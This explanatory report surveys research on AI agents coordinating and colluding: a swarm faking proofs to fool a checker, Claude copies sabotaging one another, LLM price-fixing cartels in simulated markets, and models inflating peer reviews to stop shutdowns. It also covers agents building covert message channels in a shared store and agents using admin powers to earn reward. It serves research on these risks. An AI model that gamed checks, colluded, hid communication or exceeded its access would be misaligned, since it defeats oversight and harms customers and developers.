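The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first hour. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 472*, a newsletter about AI research, one agent then found that it could fool the checker by overriding the mathematical notation in a problem, which made a trivial proof pass. Over the next 27 minutes, the swarm got fake proofs accepted for all 34 remaining problems. The trick spread first through the library, which displayed each fake proof as a success, and later through private messages.

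Nine agents used the trick without much hesitation, and another five joined in after holding back at first. Some had seen fake proofs accepted and decided that the warning in the prompt was a bluff. Others had lost problems to cheats while still working on them, since a problem left the pool as soon as anyone submitted an accepted proof. The largest group, 62 agents, never noticed the cheating because it was over so quickly.

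The remaining 24 refused to cheat and objected. One filed bug reports, demanded disqualifications and stopped working until someone restored order. Another posted "This conference is a sham!" on the public board. Several proposed technical fixes. None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody at Google was monitoring the complaints channel during the run, and the agents had no way to remove a fake proof or penalise whoever submitted it.

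The agents mostly broke the rules alongside each other without coordinating. Those that cheated were competing for the same problems, and an agent can copy a rival's trick without any joint plan. The private messages come closer to collusion, because agents used them to share the trick.

The protests are the more surprising result, because in July hundreds of OpenAI agents joined an attack and none of them told a human. Google's model may be more honest, but its agents were also explicitly banned from cheating and had a tool for complaints, while some of the OpenAI agents believed they had no way to report anything. One run of one model is not enough to show whether the difference came from the model or the circumstances.

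### Copies of Claude at war

Agents that run on the same model do not always cooperate. For *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same piece of software, each in a different programming language. The copies started with no information about each other.

Every model Anthropic tested soon assumed the others were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them. Agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs. Some disguised their own code as another agent's. Anthropic ran 120 of these contests for each model. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, although in some, one agent had first locked the others out. With the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or did not end within the four hours.

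The same report describes Claude agents working together productively at Anthropic's request. A group of 45 agents searched open-source software for security flaws, built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw. Claude agents also fixed prices in a simulated market (see the next section). Anthropic thus found cooperation, collusion and open conflict among its own models, depending on what it had asked the agents to do.

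### Mixed groups

All the experiments described so far used copies of a single model. Agents on the open internet will also meet agents from other developers, and there is much less evidence about how they behave together. Copies may cooperate more easily because they share training and habits. According to a summary by Abrahamsson and colleagues, Hayler and colleagues found that frontier agents coordinated well with copies of themselves in simple games but poorly with other models. Those agents knew they had a partner. Eichhorn and colleagues did not mix models, so their results don't show whether a model that ignores its own copies would answer a message from a different model.

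The most detailed study of a mixed group is Emergence World, a simulated town built by Emergence AI. Ten agents lived in it for 15 days. They had to earn energy to survive, and they could propose and vote on new rules. The existing rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the agents had tools for punching, stealing and setting fires. Emergence AI ran four towns with one model each and a fifth with a mixture of all four models.

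The table combines the crime totals from Emergence AI's blog post, *Emergence World*, with the rates in the company's May paper, also titled *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Crimes in its own town | Agents alive at the end | Actions that were crimes, own town | Actions that were crimes, mixed town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
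| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 0.04% |

The blog post notes that the Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up "intimidation and theft" in the mixed town, and it suggests that a safe agent can learn bad habits from its peers. The paper's figures make this effect look very small. The two Claude agents in the mixed town took 8,168 actions between them, of which three were crimes, including two thefts. The same agent committed all three. The Grok agents changed much more, and in the opposite direction, with their crime rate falling to about a tenth of its level in their own town.

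Neither change is solid evidence, because the published numbers come from one run of each town. The agents in a town react to one another, so an early theft can set off a feud that shapes the next two weeks. That makes ten agents in one town closer to one observation than to ten. Emergence AI ran each town several times and reports that the broad pattern held while the numbers varied. Without knowing how much they varied, we can't tell whether the three crimes by Claude agents might have happened by chance in an all-Claude town too.

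In the mixed town, results varied widely even among the three Gemini agents. Two of them together committed 216 of the 237 crimes counted in the paper, and the third committed three. The total is also uncertain, since the blog post gives 352. The models were cheaper versions, not each company's best. Akkil and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and make no statistical claims about which model behaves better.

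Most of the crimes were attacks by agents on one another rather than collusion. Vote-buying was closer to collusion, but it mostly failed. Grok agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes in their own town, and the researchers could confirm only two completed trades across all five towns. The all-Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged others for credits, the town's currency, while falsely claiming to have none.

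Emergence AI then studied collusion more directly, running eight simulations of how frontier models from around the world handle cybersecurity threats. *AI agents collude to bypass guardrails, a new study shows* (Angelo, 2026) reported in September that agents could easily team up to get around safety restrictions. Eight simulations are enough to show that this can happen, but too few to establish how often it does or to rank the models by how prone they are to it.

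### Chinese and open-weight models

Much less is known about Chinese models. The best evidence comes from Eichhorn and colleagues, who tested two open-weight models from DeepSeek. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash posted about five messages per run, the same as Anthropic's Fable, and gained little from doing so. Neither DeepSeek model received the note in the shared folder. Abrahamsson and colleagues tested no open-weight models and name this as a gap for future work. Google's swarm and Emergence World contained no Chinese models either.

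Another study suggests that open-weight models may also side with other AI systems against the people in charge. Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz tested seven models, three of them open-weight, according to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026). They found that a model supervising another might inflate the other model's performance review if it thought a bad review would get that model shut down. This is closer to collusion than posting on a message board, because it defeats a check that people rely on. But the supervisor can do it alone, without any help from the model under review.

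The lack of a known incident involving Chinese agents is weak evidence that they behave better. OpenAI and AISI discovered their incidents on their own computers and published reports. Someone who runs a thousand copies of an open-weight model at home may not check what the copies do, or may not tell anyone.

### Does the developer or the country predict coordination?

On present evidence, knowing who developed an agent does little to predict whether it will coordinate. In Eichhorn and colleagues' study, OpenAI made both the model that communicated most and one of those that did not communicate at all. Google's models almost never coordinated through the shared store, but its newer Argon organised joint work better than any other model. Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 coordinated in every valid run of one experiment, while the later Haiku 5.5 posted nothing in another. Those two experiments differ,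 so the results do not show that Anthropic's models have changed, only that generalising from a single test is risky.

Capability is a somewhat better guide to which models coordinate. In Eichhorn and colleagues' study, models that did well alone tended to post more messages, most clearly among OpenAI's models. But Argon did only slightly better alone than Fable and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and posted about six times as many. Abrahamsson and colleagues found no such pattern. OpenAI's smallest model coordinated in most of their runs, while Google's Pro model coordinated in none.

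The case for a difference between countries is even weaker, because it would rest largely on two DeepSeek models in one experiment. One of them, V4.1 Flash, fell well within the American models' range of 0 to 35 messages. Nobody has yet published a controlled test of whether American and Chinese agents cooperate in the same group.

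## When do agents collude in markets and games?

Researchers can measure collusion more exactly from agents' profits in a market than from a count of their messages. A count shows that agents communicated, but not what they gained or how much others lost. With economic theory, researchers can predict what firms would earn if they competed and what they would earn if they colluded fully, then see where the agents' profits fall between the two.

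### Two firms in a textbook market

Suppose two firms sell identical bottled water from springs that cost nothing to run. Each firm decides how many bottles to sell, and the price is P = 120 − Q, where Q is the total number of bottles both firms sell. Economists call this Cournot competition, after the French mathematician who described it in 1838.

A firm that sells q₁ bottles while its rival sells q₂ earns q₁ × (120 − q₁ − q₂), which is highest when q₁ = (120 − q₂)/2. Each firm's quantity is the best response to the other's only when both sell 40. The price is then 40 and each firm earns 1,600.

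A monopolist would sell 60 bottles at a price of 60. If the two firms agree to sell that total and split it equally, each sells 30 bottles and earns 1,800. But each is then tempted to cheat, because if one firm keeps to 30, the other earns the most by selling 45.

| Situation | Bottles sold (A, B) | Price | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 40, 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
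| Both collude | 30, 30 | 60 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| A cheats | 45, 30 | 45 | 2,025 | 1,350 |

In a single round, cheating pays. It may not pay if the firms meet again and again. Suppose each firm colludes until the other cheats and then competes forever, a strategy known as a grim trigger. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value today of earning 1 in the next round. A firm that always colludes earns 1,800 per round, which is worth 1,800/(1 − δ) in total. A cheat earns 2,025 once and 1,600 in every later round, which is worth 2,025 + 1,600δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that colluding is at least as good when

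1,800 ≥ 2,025(1 − δ) + 1,600δ

or δ ≥ 225/425, about 0.53. The 225 is what a firm gains by cheating once, and the 425 is the difference between a cheat's profit and the competitive profit. Firms that value the next round at least 53% as much as the current one can therefore keep prices high without ever speaking. They must also not know which round will be the last, since neither would have a reason to hold back in that round, and so none in the round before it either.

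The profit-gain index turns this into a scale:

index = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

All three profits are per firm. The index is 0 under competition and 1 under full collusion. If each firm earns 1,700, the index is (1,700 − 1,600)/(1,800 − 1,600) = 0.5. The index measures how much sellers gain, which is different from how much buyers lose. At that profit, the price is about 46, less than a third of the way from 40 to 60.

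### Programs that learned to punish

The index comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), which studied much simpler programs than today's agents. Two programs acted as competing firms in a simulated market and chose prices instead of quantities. Their products differed slightly, so the cheaper firm didn't win every customer.

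Each program used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. It kept a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation, where the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round. With 15 possible prices, that made 225 situations and 3,375 scores. After each round the program updated one of them:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + δ × best score in the new situation)

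The learning rate, α, sets how much the latest round counts. The programs started by choosing prices at random and gradually shifted to the price with the highest score. They could not communicate, had no prior information about the market and were not instructed to collude.

Their index ended up between 0.7 and 0.9, depending on the settings. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as a monopolist's.

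High prices alone do not prove collusion, because a badly designed program may overcharge by mistake. Calvano and colleagues therefore checked whether the high prices depended on the threat of punishment. In their market, a grim trigger needs a discount factor of at least about 0.40, and they had set it at 0.95. When they lowered it to 0.35, the index fell from over 0.8 to 0.16. Programs with no memory, which could not punish anyone, also priced almost competitively. Programs with memory responded to a price cut by charging low prices for a limited time, then gradually returned to the old level.

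Collusion weakened as the researchers added firms but was still substantial with three or four. The main doubt about the result's relevance was that the programs learned slowly. With typical settings, they took 850,000 rounds on average to settle, which would be over 19 months for a shop that changed its prices once a minute. However, they began raising prices much earlier than that.

### Language models that set prices

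Language models do not need this long training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put them in the same kind of market and told each one, in everyday language, to maximise its firm's long-term profit. The agents saw all the prices from each round and the demand for their own product. They could not send messages, and nobody told them that their competitor was also a machine.

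Pairs of agents quickly and consistently reached prices well above the competitive level, though how far above depended on a few lines of the prompt. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to those of a monopoly. A company could write either version without intending collusion, so a regulator who read the prompts would have trouble telling which was harmful.

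Fish and colleagues define collusion more loosely than the earlier study, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without human design. But they also looked for punishment, and found that agents tended to answer a rival's low price with low prices of their own for several rounds, with the response weakening over time.

The prompt that led to higher prices also led agents to write more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers rewound a simulation, replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage from another session about avoiding price wars, and let the simulation continue. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence of why the agents raised prices than their written reasoning alone, which may not reflect what drives a model's choices.

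The paper's August 2026 revision reports that the results hold with GPT-5.2, which is much more capable than the models available when the work began. They also hold when demand is noisy, when the two firms differ, and in auctions where the highest bidder pays its own bid.

Agents can also collude by dividing a market between them. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tests enforceable rules for simulated markets, builds on an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products. It describes how those firms came to specialise in different products without exchanging messages, so each faced less competition. It also cites work by Affonso on shopping agents, in which the colluding parties were not competitors. A platform and its sellers separately learned strategies that exploited the agents' biases.

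### Cartels in a chat channel

When agents can talk, they often fix prices openly. In *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, three buyers and three sellers traded in a simulated auction for eight rounds. Each agent could send messages or stay silent. The prompt told agents to maximise their own profit and mentioned that they could send messages, but did not suggest a use for them.

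Models from all seven developers in the test used the chat to form cartels. Sellers agreed on minimum prices and took turns winning the best trades. "Let's rotate who gets the high bid", one Grok 4 agent wrote. OpenAI's o3 then scored each record out of 10 for how illegal the conduct looked. The table shows the share of games that scored at least 7.

| Model | Developer | Games scoring 7 or more |
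|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 75% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 71% |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 62% |
| Qwen-3 235B | Alibaba | 57% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 51% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | Mistral | 47% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 32% |
| Grok 3 Mini Beta | xAI | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | 26% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 23% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 19% |

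As with the message boards, a model's developer predicts little about its rank. xAI made both the top and bottom models in the table. Models from the two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Alibaba, fall within the range of the American models. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the ranking is little help in choosing a model now.

The scoring is the weakest part of the study. The judge was also a contestant, so it may have scored reasoning like its own too leniently. The post also lists nearly the same message, from the same game, under both Qwen-3 and Grok 3 Beta. Both agents may have sent it, or one of the attributions may be wrong.

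The judge also seems to have counted some ordinary bargaining, since several of the quoted messages are from a seller proposing a price to a buyer. Such a deal harms competition only if it shuts out others or supports a wider scheme. The score reflects how the conduct looked to o3, not how far prices rose, so it can't be converted into the profit-gain index. The messages show that models will propose price-fixing without prompting, but the percentages are much less reliable.

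### Vending machines

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in business, gives agents more time to cooperate or come into conflict. In its Vending-Bench Arena, agents run competing simulated vending machines at the same location and can email each other. Andon Labs tells each agent to do whatever it takes to maximise its bank balance at the end of a year.

In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 recruited all three competitors into a price-fixing cartel, according to the fan site Claude World. One of them was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so cartels can include models from different developers.

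Anthropic later found that its training on business skills and withstanding hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty and other misbehaviour. It had used this training for Opus 4.7 but left it out for Opus 4.8. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the new model no longer lied about refunds or used its control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. It still fixed prices, though less often than earlier Claude models. In one run, it reasoned about whether this was collusion, concluded that the simulation allowed it, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%.

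The new model was also worse at business. It sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted supplier prices roughly twice as high. The training that Anthropic removed may have taught useful toughness along with dishonesty, but the two models may differ in other ways, so this was not a controlled experiment. Some cartels remained without that training, so they must have had another cause.

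Price-fixing became more common again with the next model. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten even if the models were equally prone to collude. In five Arena runs, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

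Recognising that collusion is wrong does not guarantee that a model will avoid it. Fable 5 recognised that its own conduct was wrong. In one run it called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing it anyway as "market stabilization".

By July an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was proposing cartels as well. It was competing with Anthropic's Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a Chinese model. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol suggested that none of them sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). The cut took one cent off Sol's 65-cent margin, and customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option.

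The Cournot example predicts this cheating, and it was common. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. A count of cartels therefore overstates the harm to customers, since a short-lived cartel costs them little. The agreement between Sol, Opus 5 and Kimi shows that American and Chinese models can agree to collude, but one episode doesn't show how often they would do so or how long their agreements would last.

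### Accepting an unfair advantage

All agents in the auction and vending experiments could communicate in the same ways. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tests whether an agent would accept a private advantage after being told it was unfair to the other players.

The researchers used two four-player games. In Liar's Bar, players put cards face down and make claims about them, and the next player can challenge a suspected lie. In Cleanup, players compete for apples that stop growing if nobody cleans the river. The researchers offered an agent either a private channel to one partner or a set of strategic hints that only the pair would see. The agent could refuse without penalty, and either tool worked only if the chosen partner also agreed.

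Ten of the 12 models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused, but they accepted the tools when Zeng and Rudzicz described them without mentioning unfairness.

| Model | Tool | Accepted when described as unfair | Accepted when described neutrally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Private channel | 0% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Private hints | 0% | 90% |
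| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Private channel | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Private hints | 0% | 49% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also accepted the neutral offer after refusing the one described as unfair. This does not prove bad intent, since an agent may see nothing wrong with a private channel until someone points it out. But real opportunities to collude seldom come with a warning, so a refusal in a test that includes one is weak evidence of what the model would do without it.

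Claude Sonnet 4.5's refusals may not have been about fairness, since it also turned down tools that every player could use on equal terms. Qwen2.5-72B accepted those tools every time, which suggests that it was weighing fairness.

The instruction to win explains some of the acceptances. When the researchers stopped telling models to maximise their points and survival, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, and DeepSeek R1's fell from 100% to 24%. GPT-4.1 still accepted the private channel every time, and all eight open-weight models behaved as before.

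Collusion also depends on the partner agreeing, so one model that refuses can block a great deal of it if others keep choosing that model. GPT-4.1 accepted the hints every time but chose Claude as its partner in 97% of cases. Claude always declined, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance.

Once an alliance formed, its members worked together against the other players and gained a lasting lead. The researchers showed this only with four small open-weight models. Some of the collusion was also written into the hints, since those for Liar's Bar told the partners not to challenge each other. People play both games to win, and in one they win by lying, so a model that accepts an advantage in a card game might be more careful with a customer's money.

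### Collusion within a team

Collusion in teams needs a different measure because there is no competitive profit to use as a baseline. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives agents a shared task, such as dividing up software jobs or arranging transfers of hospital patients. The agents discuss a plan, then each chooses its actions, and a formula scores the combined result.

A subgroup counts as collusive if its choices lower the team's score by at least some threshold Δ. Formally, F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ, where F(x*) is the team's score in normal operation and F(x) is its score with the subgroup's choices. This loss is called regret. For example, if a hospital team normally scores 100 but scores 85 when two agents favour their own wards, the regret is 15, so the two agents count as collusive under a threshold of 10.

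The framework also allows for divided loyalties. It models an agent as maximising

(1 − λ) × the team's score + λ × the subgroup's score

λ ranges from 0, for an agent loyal to the team, to 1, for an agent that ignores it. Collusion is unprompted if the researchers give the agents only the team's goal but the agents behave as if λ were above zero.

Measuring regret alone could count incompetence as collusion, so a language model also reads the agents' messages and judges whether they planned to collude. Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and no reason to misuse it. Most of the 19 models they tested showed some tendency to collude. But agents often planned in their messages to collude and then chose actions that did the team no harm, which the researchers call "collusion on paper".

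This finding is a reason to distrust any measure based only on what agents write, including the scores in the auction study. The judge may also be too quick to label private messages as collusion. In the paper's example of an unprompted exchange, one agent tells another which poster job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicates, which most managers would be pleased to see in a private email between colleagues.

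### From simulations to real markets

These experiments make collusion easier than it usually is. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) lists the conditions under which people sustain a cartel: a few parties meet repeatedly, can see what the others do and can punish anyone who cheats; new competitors find it hard to enter; and outside supervision is weak. The simulations meet most of these conditions by design, with two to six agents, the same opponents in every round, no newcomers and no competition authority.

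Collusion is harder to sustain among more firms. In the Cournot example, if ten firms instead of two share the market, each gets only a tenth of the monopoly profit, so cheating becomes relatively more attractive. The discount factor needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.53 with two firms to 0.57 with three and 0.75 with ten. Each firm must also work out who cheated, which is harder when there are more firms.

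But some real markets suit algorithms well. Calvano and colleagues point out that sellers on Amazon can look up any product's current and past prices automatically, and cite research showing that over a third of the vendors of popular items there had automated their pricing by 2015. Frequent price changes also help, because when the next round is only an hour away, its profits are worth almost as much as profits now. The discount factor is then close to 1, and even ten firms could pass the threshold.

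Field evidence is limited but points the same way. The rise in margins at German petrol stations happened in a real market, though with simpler software. Fish and colleagues cite research that found markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing, but those firms may differ from others in ways that also raise markups. Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have adopted pricing tools based on generative AI, as has Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, Xianyu. None of this is evidence that language models have fixed prices in a live market.

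Agents may also behave differently when the stakes are real. Andon Labs found that both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 often identified the setting as a simulation and used this as an excuse. A company can forbid its pricing agent to contact competitors, and has good reason to, because American prosecutors have warned that blaming the model is no defence. But such a ban would not have changed the outcome of the experiment by Fish and colleagues, because the agents never exchanged messages.

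The market results apply least well to groups like the one that attacked Hugging Face, whose members had little reason to betray one another. Newcomers also brought skills, login details and spare computing time, so there is no theoretical reason to expect larger swarms to break down as larger cartels tend to.

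## Why do agents coordinate when nobody asked them to?

OpenAI attributes the cooperation among the agents that attacked Hugging Face to a rare combination of circumstances: some tasks were impossible, the models kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goal. Its review also found habits that the models had picked up in training. Profit, which leads firms to form cartels, doesn't explain the cooperation because the agents had nothing to sell.

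These causes can work together. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to look for help, while training affects whether it thinks of asking another agent. The evidence is strongest for causes that researchers can switch on and off, such as the wording of a prompt or a note from another agent. It is weaker for training, where the public evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's review of its own records. METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of how the behaviour arose in training.

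### Impossible tasks and automatic scoring

An automatic scorer checks whether an agent has produced the right result. On ExploitGym, an agent with an impossible task gets no credit for reporting that it is impossible, so it can only score by cheating. In July this gave agents with quite different tasks the same problem.

The records fit this explanation. Nearly all the tasks that agents discussed on the board were ones no model had ever solved. OpenAI also found that agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to take part. METR adds that hacking tasks made agents more likely to discover the board. An agent trying to break into a program often looks for other versions of it, and the obvious place to look was the software store that held the messages.

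But these are observations rather than experiments, so the factors are hard to separate. Agents with hard tasks work longer, which gives them more time to come across a message board, whatever their motive. The task doesn't have to be impossible, either. The agents on the German wiki were short of time, and some agents in the British test broke the rules even though they had everything they needed.

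Agents' instructions also affect how they behave. After the attack, OpenAI used ExploitGym to test how often its models broke into infrastructure outside their task. It reports that the rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software of its public products. The test did not measure messages between agents, but it suggests that an impossible task doesn't have to lead to an attack.

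### A shared resource becomes a channel

Agents can exchange messages only if one can write somewhere that another can read. OpenAI found that agents in training sometimes wrote notes in shared systems as a memory aid or to test how a system worked. Other agents came across these notes, inferred that they were not alone and realised that they could use the same system to collaborate.

OpenAI illustrates this with a made-up web address. An agent puts its answer to question 12 and a request for the answer to question 19 into the address. If the address appears on a shared index page, every agent that reads the page can read the message.

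Closing one channel may not stop agents from coordinating. After OpenAI restricted what agents could do in the store, the agents switched from files to folder names. METR found that they also used labels on stored items and requests for discussion pages with invented names.

A channel alone does not make agents talk. When Eichhorn and colleagues gave agents an empty shared folder, none of them started a conversation. Agents can also collude without a private channel. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a simulated market where they all paid the same wholesale price. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices by the third round, while those without one matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public list.

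### Training agents to take orders from other agents

OpenAI trains its frontier models to work in teams. A model can launch a few subagents, give each one part of its task and exchange information with them through an official tool. A subagent does well in this training by accepting its assignment and reporting back. OpenAI believes that the habit of working with other agents carried over to situations where the tool was missing.

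Its records give this some support. In rare cases, agents in training improvised their own channels without the tool, and training reinforced the behaviour. In one training run behind the model that drove the July attack, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, became much more common.

The model may also have learned to use a message board through direct practice, because OpenAI trained it while the first board was running.

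The records do not show how much subagent training contributed. A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one with the team exercises and one without, and compare how often each contacts other agents unasked. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers the answer important in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* because he would worry less about a habit from subagent training than about a general strategy that models discover because it earns reward. A developer can change the team exercises, but the general strategy might reappear in any training that rewards success. Anderson notes that Anthropic's agents also coordinated in the British test. He thinks Anthropic probably trains subagents in a similar way, but this is a guess.

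Obedience seems to explain how agents divided the work in July better than why they joined the attack. Only a quarter of the agents whose reasons METR classified joined partly because another agent assigned them to it.

### Reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt a task many times, scoring each attempt, and making the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. If cheating earns a high score and nobody notices, training reinforces it as much as it would honest work.

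OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a hidden piece of software and could only send it inputs and compare the outputs. The agent found a flaw that gave it access to the software, copied the software and earned a reward. Another agent had to set a post on a mock social media site to a particular time, but the site had no function for this. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator-level powers and used them to change the time, which also earned a reward. Both cheating and this kind of probing became more common during the training that led to the July models.

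A small calculation shows how such a habit can spread. Suppose an agent probes its environment in 10% of its attempts. These attempts succeed 60% of the time, and the rest succeed 20% of the time. If training makes each kind of attempt more common in proportion to its success, the share with probing after one round is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.25

It is 50% after two rounds and 75% after three, although nobody wanted the agent to probe. Real training moves in the same direction, but in much smaller steps.

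In December, van der Weij and colleagues proposed Trait Selection Decomposition, a general framework for measuring such pressures by quantifying why a trait becomes more common during reinforcement learning (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Apollo Research, 2026). The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many settings, such as seeking reward.

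Varied training gives reward-seeking more practice than narrower strategies. If a developer spends 1,000 rounds of training on one kind of task, a trick that works only there has 1,000 rounds in which to spread. If the developer divides the rounds evenly among 100 kinds of task, the same trick has only ten. Reward-seeking, or working out what the scorer rewards, helps with every kind, so it still has 1,000. *Physics of RL*, a post that uses a simple mathematical model, similarly finds that reward-seeking comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at first.

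Evidence from real models is mixed. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect. The models differ in many ways, so the second result does not refute the first, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seekers.

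Developers may not notice when a model learns to exploit shortcuts during training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes models that learned shortcuts, such as manipulating an exposed score, in four controlled environments. In some cases, their normal performance stayed the same or improved while the shortcut became more common.

The link between reward-seeking and coordination is an inference. A model that seeks reward should work with others when this raises its score, and nearly all the agents in METR's sample joined the attack partly because of the scoring system. But some agents helped others with no benefit to themselves. METR describes agents that left scripts running to report on the scorer after their own tasks had ended. One recognised that it would never see the result and left its script running for its peers. Reward-seeking does not explain this well,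 though a habit of cooperation learned in subagent training might.

### Copies that think alike

People who lose each other in a railway station often head for the main clock without having agreed to. Copies of one model may be even better at making the same choice without planning it. In one Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. Agents in a writing workshop repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had given them a subject.

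Copies that need help may therefore look for it in the same place and invent the same ways to communicate. In July, two agents set up personal mailboxes on the message board about five hours apart, and METR believes that the second did not get the idea from the first. But nearly all the agents on the board also had the same store and the same type of task, which might have led even different models to the same idea. Running the test with a mixture of models would help separate these explanations.

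Agents can act alike without cooperating. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do worse if both betray, Anthropic's agents all betrayed one another at the same time. In another experiment, agents sharing a system that could handle only a limited number of jobs flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

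Similar agents are also more likely to fail at the same time. Suppose each of 100 agents has a 1% chance of breaking a rule on any given day, for an average of one rule-breaker a day. If the agents decide independently, more than five will almost never break the rule on the same day. If they always decide alike, all 100 will break it on an average of one day in 100, and none will on the other days. Testing a single agent would give the same 1% rate in both cases.

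Anderson argues that AI companies underestimate this kind of correlated failure. Hundreds of copies of a model could turn against their developer at once, without any secret long-term goal, if something in a shared environment, such as a company's code repository, triggered them all. The July attack is only a partial example because its agents joined over hours and days, after reading one another's messages.

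### Imitation of peers

An agent may treat what other agents do as a sign that a method works or is acceptable. In July, many more agents joined the attack once others had shown that it worked. Agents also copied one another's inventions. METR found an agent that examined another's mailbox, decided to adopt the new convention and created its own mailbox, which eventually held 124 entries.

The best experimental evidence comes from Eichhorn and colleagues' study, in which a hidden note prompted two OpenAI models to write back. Contact from a peer can therefore start communication, but the note only asked for data, so the study does not show that a peer can persuade an agent to do something harmful.

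The July figures may exaggerate the influence of peers. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for a way to cheat. Their peers may have given them an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. He also cites Papadopoulos and colleagues, who studied how bad ideas spread between agents and found that the risk is currently easy to reduce.

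More capable models may also be harder to mislead. Anthropic had an agent choose between options such as travel routes based on reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied, without warning it that a source might be unreliable. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed at about 85%. But resisting a lie is different from resisting an invitation to cheat, and Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the rule-breaking in the British test.

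### Safe agents in an unsafe group

Safety is non-compositional when a group can be unsafe even though each member is safe alone. Suppose an agent that gets stuck starts a message board in one run out of 1,000, but joins an existing board nine times out of ten. If a developer tests it alone 100 times, there is about a 90% chance that it never starts a board, so it will probably pass. If the developer then runs 10,000 stuck agents that share one store, about ten of them will start a board, and thousands may join.

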